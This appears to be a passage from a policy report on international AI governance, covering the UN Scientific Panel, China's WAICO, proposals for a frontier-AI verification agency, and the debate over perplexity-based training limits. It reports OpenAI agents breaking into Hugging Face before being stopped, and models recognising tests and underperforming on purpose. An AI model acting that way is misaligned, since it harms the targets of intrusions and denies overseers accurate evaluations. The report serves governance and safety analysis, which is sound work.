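| Who commissions it | Its member governments | UN General Assembly | Governments at the Bletchley summit |
| Who writes | Scientists | The 40 members, with drafting help from UN staff | Independent experts under Bengio |
| Governments' control over the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary | None | Comments from their nominees, without a veto |
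| How often | Every six to seven years | Every year, with briefs in between | Roughly every year, with short updates |
| Subject | Climate change | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| Disagreement | Governments negotiate until none objects to the summary | "Broad consensus"; members need not endorse every point | Describes where experts differ; contributors need not endorse every point |

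Neither AI assessment makes policy recommendations. Both can report a dispute without resolving it, which lets them publish quickly. The Panel's section on the economy reports disagreement well. It gives forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under one per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with sharply lower wages, and explains which assumptions produce them. But neither assessment routinely identifies which contributors hold which view, so readers cannot easily tell whether a hedged sentence reflects weak evidence or a compromise among contributors.

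Their findings differ mostly because of their scope. The 2026 Safety Report concentrates on risks from the most advanced AI, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Panel gives much more space to languages, children's rights, surveillance and work. It reports, for example, that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes.

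The two seem to disagree about loss of control. The Safety Report judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities needed for it, though they were improving in relevant areas. Seven months later, the Panel found that the conditions for it had already come together. New evidence explains part of the change, and different definitions explain some of the rest. The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, which is easier to meet than the Safety Report's definition of a system operating outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. OpenAI's agents fit the Panel's definition better because the company eventually stopped them. A government that reads only the headlines could easily conclude that the scientists had reversed their position.

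### Do they check each other?

The two reports are a limited check on each other because they share a leader and many of their sources. The Panel's Preliminary Report cites the 2026 Safety Report for the evidence dilemma, a definition of alignment problems, and the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The reports' agreement on these points is therefore not independent confirmation.

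The UN also has a Scientific Advisory Board. Its brief on AI deception, available from the United Nations University, lists the Safety Report among its resources, along with a 2024 survey of deceptive AI that the Panel also cites. Some repetition is unavoidable when several groups summarise the same research, but governments should not count this repetition as independent confirmation.

There is still a case for keeping both. The Panel's members come from a wider range of countries and disciplines, so they are better placed to notice, for example, that a safety test in English misses failures in Tigrinya. The Safety Report has a narrower subject and more contributors to cover it. Having both also gives some protection against politics, because Britain could withdraw its support from the Safety Report, or the UN's 2027 review could end the Panel. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded,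 expects the Panel's next annual report to inform the Dialogue in May 2027, a few months before that review.

Modest changes would help the UN Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report check each other better. They could use the same definitions of terms such as loss of control, and each could ask people who worked on neither report to examine the other's most important claims. It would also help if different people led them. Bengio's experience probably helped the Panel produce a report within months, but having him lead both exposes both assessments to the same blind spots and to the same attacks on his views.

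### Neither can see inside the companies

Both assessments rely mainly on published research, which often doesn't cover the newest models. The Preliminary Report acknowledges that developers largely design their own safety evaluations and that government experts mostly receive the test data companies choose to share. Some methods for detecting deception require access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders can get only with the company's permission. Neither the Panel nor the Safety Report has the right to demand this data or access.

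According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research model that the public could not use. A scientist who studied every model on the market would not have examined it. For its brief, the Panel used disclosures by the two companies and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These sources all came after the break-in.

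A confidential channel like the one Suleyman and colleagues proposed could give the Panel earlier notice, at least from companies willing to use it. The channel would not need a treaty, but the Panel would need secure systems, staff who can interpret the data, and a rule on what to do when a company's private results contradict its public claims. A company that expects bad results could still decline to share them. To get information from that company, governments would have to require disclosure by law or give an inspector the right to look.

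## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is probably the first treaty-based organisation devoted entirely to AI. By November 2026 China had persuaded 37 other countries to sign the treaty that founds it. WAICO's main work will be helping developing countries to use AI. A right to inspect AI companies would need a treaty, but no public account of this one mentions inspectors.

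### From a statement of principles to a treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. In the text it submitted to a UN commission, China (2025) warns that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee, and asks governments to give equal weight to development and security and to build an open and fair system of governance through dialogue. The initiative did not itself create an organisation.

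The Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). It made the proposal at the World AI Conference, which China holds every year in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

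The preparations took place mostly out of public view. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that officials presenting a white paper on global governance in June 2026 said they were stepping up the work. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country other than China had formally announced it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement in Shanghai.

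The Solar Alliance took about as long to get its first signatures, but India had France as a co-founder from the start, while China made its proposal alone.

### What is known about the agreement

The full text of the agreement does not appear to be public, and most of what is known comes from Chinese officials and state media. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the organisation's status and aims in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The longest official summary, CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), lists the subjects the agreement covers but gives few details of the rules on each. The RCC, a group of communications authorities from post-Soviet countries, lists the organisation's functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

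| Subject | What is known | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | An independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Purpose | To promote cooperation and global governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Functions | Harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together, supporting open-source AI | RCC |
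| Organs | The agreement sets out a structure, but the summary does not describe it | CCTV News |
| Voting | The agreement contains decision-making procedures, but the summary does not describe them | CCTV News |
| Admission | Any willing government, under the 2025 plan; the agreement has membership rules, but the summary does not describe them | Outlook Business; CCTV News |
| Budget | No known details | None |
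| Entry into force | The number of ratifications needed is not known | None |

The missing details are the ones a government would most want to see before joining. Suppose WAICO has to choose between a technical standard from a Chinese company and one from a Brazilian company. If it decides by consensus, China can block the Brazilian standard, but Laos could also block the Chinese one. Under majority voting, China could lose, but a member that pays for most of the organisation can influence its partners in other ways.

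CCTV News reports that members will act on the basis of sovereign equality and consultation, which may mean they will decide by consensus. This is weak evidence about the voting rule, though, because "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" is a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy.

### Who has signed

Official announcements name only some of the first 29 signatories. Stan, citing Reuters, lists six countries from Europe and Latin America, ten from Africa and 12 from Asia, which with China makes 29. Another eight signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

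| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and five others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa and eight others | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

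That makes 37 signatories, but in November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, so one more country must have signed. The later signatories evidently count as founders too, which suggests that China cared more about adding members than about rewarding the first to sign.

Some founders are close partners of China, such as Russia and Belarus, but a signature does not always indicate political alignment. Vietnam has a long-running dispute with China over the South China Sea. Serbia and Georgia are candidates for EU membership and would have to apply the EU's AI law if admitted. Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. This fits CCTV News' report that membership does not affect a country's cooperation with others. Joining several bodies may be a sensible way for a small state to get help from whichever one provides it.

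No member of the G7 or the EU has joined. This limits what WAICO could do about frontier AI even if its members wanted strict rules. A WAICO safety rule could apply to Chinese developers but not to those in the United States, which has far more computing power than China.

Still, WAICO's founder is one of the two countries that matter most for AI, whereas the Solar Alliance has worked without the main producer of solar panels.

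### India's absence

India has not signed the agreement, and its government does not appear to have publicly explained why. Indian officials' comments about capacity gaps and new divides are not objections to WAICO, whose stated aims are much the same.

Commentators have had to guess at India's motives. A fellow at the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi suggests in The Week that India may have security concerns and may also dislike WAICO's positioning as an alternative to Western approaches to AI governance. Joining could make a bad impression on India's Western partners and complicate its alignments with them.

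Rivalry with China is another plausible reason. India offers its own digital systems and AI tools to many of the same countries, and by joining WAICO it would help build an organisation based in Shanghai. Pakistan's presence among the founders probably made joining less attractive. China has likewise not joined the Solar Alliance, which has its headquarters in India.

Staying out also has disadvantages for India. The commentator in The Week argues that Washington changes its policies too often for India to rely on Western partners, and that India could lose influence over international norms if it only watches. Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa have joined WAICO, leaving India as the only one of the original five BRICS countries outside it.

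India's absence also hurts WAICO, which presents itself as an answer to the Global South. India is the world's most populous country and has one of the strongest AI sectors in the developing world.

### Training, matchmaking and standards

Capacity building is WAICO's first priority. According to CCTV News, the means are policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research, and the aim is for developing countries to benefit equally from AI.

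The second priority is a platform to match countries that need something with those that can supply it. For example, if Tanzania's agriculture ministry wanted a phone app that recognises cassava diseases, WAICO could find a developer with a suitable model, introduce the two and train local staff to test the app on Tanzanian crops. The platform would also promote open-source projects and "AI Plus", China's term for spreading AI through industry and public services.

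A buyer who has been matched with a seller still needs money for the purchase, a problem the Solar Alliance's pump programme also ran into. It is unclear from WAICO's plans who would pay for the Tanzanian app or the computing power to run it. If Chinese state banks or companies pay, the platform may deliver faster than the Solar Alliance did, but it would also be a sales channel.

Standards could matter more in the long run. A common format for testing and documenting AI systems would let a Kazakh company test its software once and sell it in Brazil and Indonesia. At the 2026 conference, Xi called for closer coordination of development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, as The Week reports.

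A standard written around one country's products could make its competitors' products harder to adopt. WAICO could reduce this risk by promoting standards that wider bodies such as the ITU have already agreed on, rather than writing its own. The public descriptions of its functions are consistent with either approach.

### No known power over developers

WAICO's aims include safety, and the RCC adds that WAICO will promote ethical and trustworthy AI. But the public accounts of its work do not mention capability thresholds, frontier model tests or incident reports. Nor do they mention any right to inspect companies or demand information from governments.

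CCTV News reports that membership will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. This wording could allow necessary constraints, but in context it seems meant to assure prospective members that joining will restrict them little, as with the Solar Alliance.

Ma's 2025 plan to begin with technical and ethical guidelines is also missing from the three priorities that CCTV News reported a year later. Work on guidelines may continue as part of the policy consensus that the platform is supposed to build, but the emphasis has moved towards practical cooperation. Although Outlook Business reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported an international consortium to deal with emerging risks at the 2025 conference, WAICO as China now describes it is not such a consortium.

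WAICO could still do some useful safety work, such as teaching Togo's regulators to test chatbots in Ewe, a language spoken there. Its members could also share methods for detecting fraud or deepfakes. But if a laboratory in Shanghai trained a dangerous model, no known provision of the agreement would let another member examine it or delay its release.

### The case for joining

WAICO offers developing countries a place in an AI organisation from the beginning. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that these countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance. This is hard to dispute, since the prominent initiatives outside the UN left out most countries. The Global Dialogue is open to all countries, but it runs no programmes.

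Practical help may be the better reason to join. Like governments in the UN's consultations, WAICO prioritizes capacity building, and China, as host, could supply much of the technology itself. China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, and it had more than 6,200 AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

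A government with few AI specialists might reasonably choose training now over waiting for a universal agreement that may never come. It loses little by trying, since it can apparently keep working with Western partners. This depends on the terms, though. A country gains choices from free training in open-source tools, but may end up with fewer if it accepts a subsidised system that only one supplier can maintain.

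### Chinese influence

China's strength as a supplier is also the main reason for caution. China proposed WAICO, provides its headquarters and is home to many of the companies that could win business through the matching platform. Outlook Business describes the organisation as a test of whether Beijing can turn economic power into lasting influence over the rules for AI.

India has a similar position in the Solar Alliance, as its host and main funder. However, a country has less at stake when it chooses a solar pump than when it chooses an AI system to handle tax records or police data. A country that builds its public services around one supplier's models may find it expensive to switch, and its government may then hesitate to vote against the supplier's home state.

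WAICO has not done anything yet, so it would be unfair to assume that China will abuse this position. Other powerful countries also host and fund international organisations, and WAICO's members can refuse projects they dislike, but they need rules that protect them when they do. A published budget, a cap on any one member's share of it and open tenders for projects would address most of the concern. The secrecy around the agreement makes it impossible to tell whether it contains any of these.

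### Partner or rival to the UN

China says WAICO will support the UN. According to CCTV News, WAICO's third priority is to uphold the UN Charter, help the UN play its role better and carry out the Global Digital Compact. But WAICO is legally independent of the UN, and the same report says only that members will explore cooperation with it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. According to Xinhua, he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He added that every nation needs a say.

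These remarks were friendly but did not endorse WAICO as the place where the world should govern AI. Ten days earlier, Guterres had used the same image of a seat at the table for the UN's own Dialogue. With 38 signatories, WAICO does not yet give every nation a seat.

Others have larger ambitions for WAICO. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the same conference that it could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. The Week reported that Xi spoke of links with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). If those groups began to settle common positions in Shanghai, countries could end up using UN meetings to announce agreements they had already reached.

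A more immediate problem is competition for people's time. A small digital ministry may have two or three officials who understand AI, and each new organisation gives them more meetings to attend. Economic Daily complains that AI governance is badly fragmented, but a body without the United States, the EU or India adds to the fragmentation, at least at first. China can correctly reply that WAICO is open to everyone and that the absent countries chose to stay away, but it was predictable that the United States would not join an AI organisation that China had designed.

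WAICO could avoid much of the overlap by running training and technical projects that the compact encourages but does not fund, and reporting the results to the Dialogue. WAICO would become more of a rival if it wrote its own rules for AI and expected its members to defend them as a bloc at the UN in New York.

### Ratification and activity since July 2026

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). This made China the first country to ratify, less than four months after the signing. On 18 November, Russia's official legal portal published a government decree accepting the agreement, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Under the law of treaties, acceptance binds a state in the same way as ratification.

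Under the decree, Russia's foreign ministry must notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China is the treaty's depositary, as India is for the Solar Alliance. Kazakov (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, adds that the ministry sees AI as another area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing.

No other approvals are known, so the 38 founding members are a poor guide to how many countries the agreement will bind. The agreement is probably not yet in force, because two approvals would be an unusually low threshold and the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still referred to WAICO's preparatory process on 9 November, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026). Guo said that China would now work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

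There is no sign yet of a director, a first governing meeting or a training programme. It is too early to criticise WAICO for this, since the Solar Alliance took almost two years to get from its first signatures to its first Assembly. WAICO has already got further than India's One Future Alliance, which never reached a treaty, but so far it has only promised benefits to its members.

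## Proposals for an agency that sets standards and verifies

Norway and Finland launched an appeal on 21 September 2026 centred on checking what the developers of the most capable models do, which WAICO's published plans do not include. The signatories want UN members to consider an institution that could set standards for frontier AI and enable verification. Proposals for such a body mostly draw on nuclear inspection or civil aviation. Either version would need something measurable to check and the cooperation of the US government, which opposes global governance of AI.

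### The September 2026 call

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb led a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), after AI systems had got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. The appeal makes three requests.

The leaders call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Compelling a company that refuses would require a law.

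Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This addresses India's fear that safety rules will widen the gap between countries.

In their most ambitious request, the leaders ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. For example, governments might agree that a model crosses a threshold if it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If tests showed that a new model could do this, the institution would call governments together.

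The Call does not mention giving the agency power to delay a release, and "enable verification" could mean employing inspectors or only approving methods for others to use. The word "explore" does not commit anyone to founding the agency. Still, heads of government were asking for the idea to be reconsidered two years after the UN's Advisory Body had declined to recommend an agency.

The Call launched with 22 signatories. Twenty-one came from 20 countries, as both Finland's president and its prime minister signed, and the other was Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

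The group extends beyond Western allies. Germany, Canada and Australia signed, as did Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan and South Africa also signed, having joined WAICO two months earlier, and evidently saw no conflict. Another signatory, the Netherlands, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States and China, which together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, were not among the launch signatories, nor were Britain, France, India and Japan.

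Formal negotiations on the institution do not appear to have begun, but follow-up has come through other channels. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 9 November, Finland joined governments, researchers and large AI companies in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (2026).

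### How nuclear inspection works

The IAEA relies on bookkeeping that outsiders can check. A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. It then declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Each site records what enters and leaves, and inspectors compare the books with what they find:

*missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock*

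A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80 should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 512, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as potentially enough for one bomb. The gap may come from diversion or from measurement error, and the inspectors have to find out which. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material.

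This system works best at sites the agency knows about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at undeclared locations. In 1997 the IAEA therefore introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. They can, for instance, swab surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. Each state has to accept the protocol separately.

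The inspectors' findings go to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can demand that a state correct a breach and can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions. The Board found Iran in breach in 2005 and reported the case early in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that December. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can therefore detect and report a violation, but it depends on powerful states to act on the report.

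OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to this model at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, saying that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI, with the ability to respond rapidly as circumstances change. The IAEA is not particularly fast, though. More than four years passed between the public exposure of Iran's undeclared facilities in 2002 and the first UN sanctions.

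### Testing the comparison

| Question | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What would inspectors count? | Plutonium and uranium, by weight and enrichment | Chips and computing time, or the abilities of a finished model |
| Where would they go? | Declared nuclear sites, and other places under the Additional Protocol | Data centres, and the internal systems of developers |
| What happens when someone steals it? | The stock shrinks | The original stays where it was |
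| How much is dangerous? | About 8 kilograms of plutonium | Governments have not agreed on a level |
| Whom do the checks mainly restrain? | States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons | They would have to restrain the leading AI powers |

Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to enriched uranium. Few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes many thousands. An agency could register and count the chips, but this would not show what they are used for, because identical chips can train a weather model or a model able to design pathogens. Uranium's enrichment level does help to reveal its purpose, since most power reactors use fuel enriched to about 5 per cent or less and weapons typically use uranium at around 90 per cent.

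A bigger difference between plutonium and AI models is that models can be copied. The theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium shows up as a shortfall in the accounts, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. An agency could inspect a developer's security, but it could not recall a model once copies had spread. This makes checks before and during training more valuable than checks afterwards.

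It also means visits to data centres would not be enough. An internal research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face break-in, so a test just before public release would have come too late. Inspectors would need to see what a company runs internally, including unreleased models. Companies guard this information closely, and an inspector who learns a new training method can take that knowledge away without removing anything physical.

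The comparison with the IAEA is weakest on who submits to inspection. The IAEA's full safeguards apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers open only selected civilian sites, and each has a veto in the Security Council. The IAEA was never designed to limit the American and Soviet arsenals, which the two governments limited through separate treaties with their own inspections.

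An agency for frontier AI would instead have to start with the United States and China. Inspecting 150 countries that train no frontier models would achieve little if the agency could not inspect those two. If it caught either of them in a breach, that country could veto action by the UN Security Council, so the agency would need another way to put pressure on its most important members.

### Certifying regulators, as in civil aviation

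*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes using trade to put pressure on countries. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify countries rather than individual companies or models. It would set minimum standards for national oversight, then audit whether each country's regulator applies them.

The idea is modeled on ICAO, which audits national aviation authorities but cannot ground an airline. In 2015 ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand's regulator. The United States then downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from adding flights there. Thailand had to recertify its airlines before ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. Thailand had a reason to act on the audit's findings because other countries controlled access to their markets.

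Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other inputs. If a member's regulator never examined its largest AI developer, an audit would expose this and the country could lose its certificate. Its exporters would then press their government to fix the problem.

This design has advantages over an AI version of the IAEA. National regulators would do most of the inspecting, so fewer foreigners would see a company's secrets. Each country could write its own law as long as it met the minimum. Willing states could start without waiting for everyone, because the trade rules give outsiders a reason to join later.

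The ban would be hard to enforce on ordinary goods. An aircraft has a registration and lands at an airport, where officials can turn it away, but it is much harder to tell whether a foreign company designed a washing machine with an uncertified model, especially since the finished product may contain no AI. The ban would probably work better for AI services, whose suppliers are easier to identify.

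The other difficulty is market power. Refusing to trade with a small country hurts that country, but the launch signatories of the September Call would also hurt themselves if they cut off American AI and the chips it runs on. The scheme would therefore be rather weak if the United States were its main target, though it would be formidable under American leadership. The EU's large market and the Dutch chip-making machines would give a group without the United States some leverage, but using it would risk a trade war.

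### What outsiders could verify now

Both models require verification. Some of it is possible today if developers cooperate, but methods that would work against a developer determined to cheat are less mature.

| What to check | What is possible now | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Finding them through satellite images, power connections and permits, and visiting by agreement | Detecting training spread across many small or hidden sites |
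| Chips | Comparing sales records with the chips on site | Tracing smuggled chips, and making monitoring features that a state cannot disable |
| Training records | Reading logs and code under confidentiality rules | Proving that the records are complete, at frontier scale and without exposing secrets |
| Model tests | Testing for dangerous abilities with the developer's help | Detecting abilities that a model hides or that later training brings out |

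Large sites are the easiest to find. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips needs well over 100 megawatts of power and is hard to conceal. But finding it does not show what the chips are used for. The same chips may run a model for customers in the morning and train a new one at night. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, makes these uses harder to tell apart because the model generates huge amounts of text during training, much as it does for customers.

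Chip counts have gaps too. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips were enough for a substantial training run at the time. An agency would need reliable records from the factory onwards, and could never be sure about chips sold before the records began.

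*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's records of how it trained its models. Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and ask the developer for the training records that explain the fingerprints. They could then rerun short stretches of the training to see whether they get the same result. A developer that had secretly trained another model would find it hard to invent consistent records. The method requires trustworthy features on the chips, and inspectors must know where nearly all the important chips are.

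Baker and colleagues (2025) combined such methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They concluded that six largely independent approaches could eventually let states oversee projects that use thousands of advanced chips. These include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. A government that defeated the monitoring devices would still have to worry that an engineer might report it. They also warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested some of the technology, and that the system would need protection against abuse.

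Testing the finished model is the most direct way to find out what governments want to know. However, some models can recognise a test and perform worse on purpose, as the Scientific Panel reported in July. An outside tester also needs deeper access than a customer gets, and for now the developer decides whether to grant it.

Anthropic is experimenting with deeper access for outside evaluators. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. The company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents.

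This falls well short of international inspection, since the company would be inviting the evaluators. Even so, it could show whether outsiders can work inside a frontier developer without badly slowing it or leaking its secrets, which matters for any future agency.

### Why a threshold is hard to define

An institution that convenes states when a model crosses a threshold needs one that can be applied to every developer. The simplest is the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Inspectors can estimate this from the number and type of chips used and how long they ran. But developers keep learning to do more with each operation, so the models that can be trained at a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

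In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure closer to ability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported it as a proposal for a metric that all companies would share. The measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over all N tokens of how surprised it was by the token that came next:

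*loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the correct token)*

*perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>*

If a model gave the correct token a probability of one half every time, its loss would be about 0.69 and its perplexity 2. Lower numbers mean better prediction. Developers calculate these measures after pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to the systems that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would help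 competitors see where OpenAI stands, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

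*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Under a limit on loss alone, a company that could release GPT-4o could also release o3.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such a limit would slow progress, using data from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did among the most capable of these models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the frontier gained ten points a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would still gain about five. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models, especially once a cap pushed those companies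 to concentrate on other methods.

Losses are also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token. For instance, if two models each have a total loss of 100 on the same page, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.77 and looks much closer to the limit. Measuring the loss per character would largely fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that an adjustment would be easy. The parties would still need a shared test text, since OpenAI measured its models on its own code.

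Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but they might catch a subtler version only by reading the training code and data. Enforcing even a single numerical limit would therefore require inspectors with access to both.

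*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop of 0.05 would have taken more than two years at the old rate, but takes about four months at the new one. An agency that reviewed its thresholds at an annual conference could therefore find that several companies had crossed one between meetings.

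Despite all this, Larsen and colleagues think the companies should adopt a limit of this kind if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, though Pachocki did not specify one. Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would notice the worst gaming and that the parties could improve the standard over time. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then make a sudden leap when it ended or someone broke it, so they would limit that research as well.

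An international agency could use perplexity as an early warning, but it would work poorly as the only trigger. Tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are closer to what governments care about, but they come late because they require an existing model. Using both would at least make it harder for a company to pass by optimising for one number. Encouragingly, the chief scientists of two rival companies published sensitive data to discuss this, and they agree that a measure is needed, but they have not yet agreed on which one.

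### The Security Council briefing

The case for verification reached the Security Council on 23 September 2026, two days after the Call. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened the meeting. It argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise that could serve peaceful or harmful ends easier to obtain.

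Four people from outside government briefed the Council, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports:

- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.
- Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and secure channels for passing on warnings.
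- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states verify commitments.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents do.

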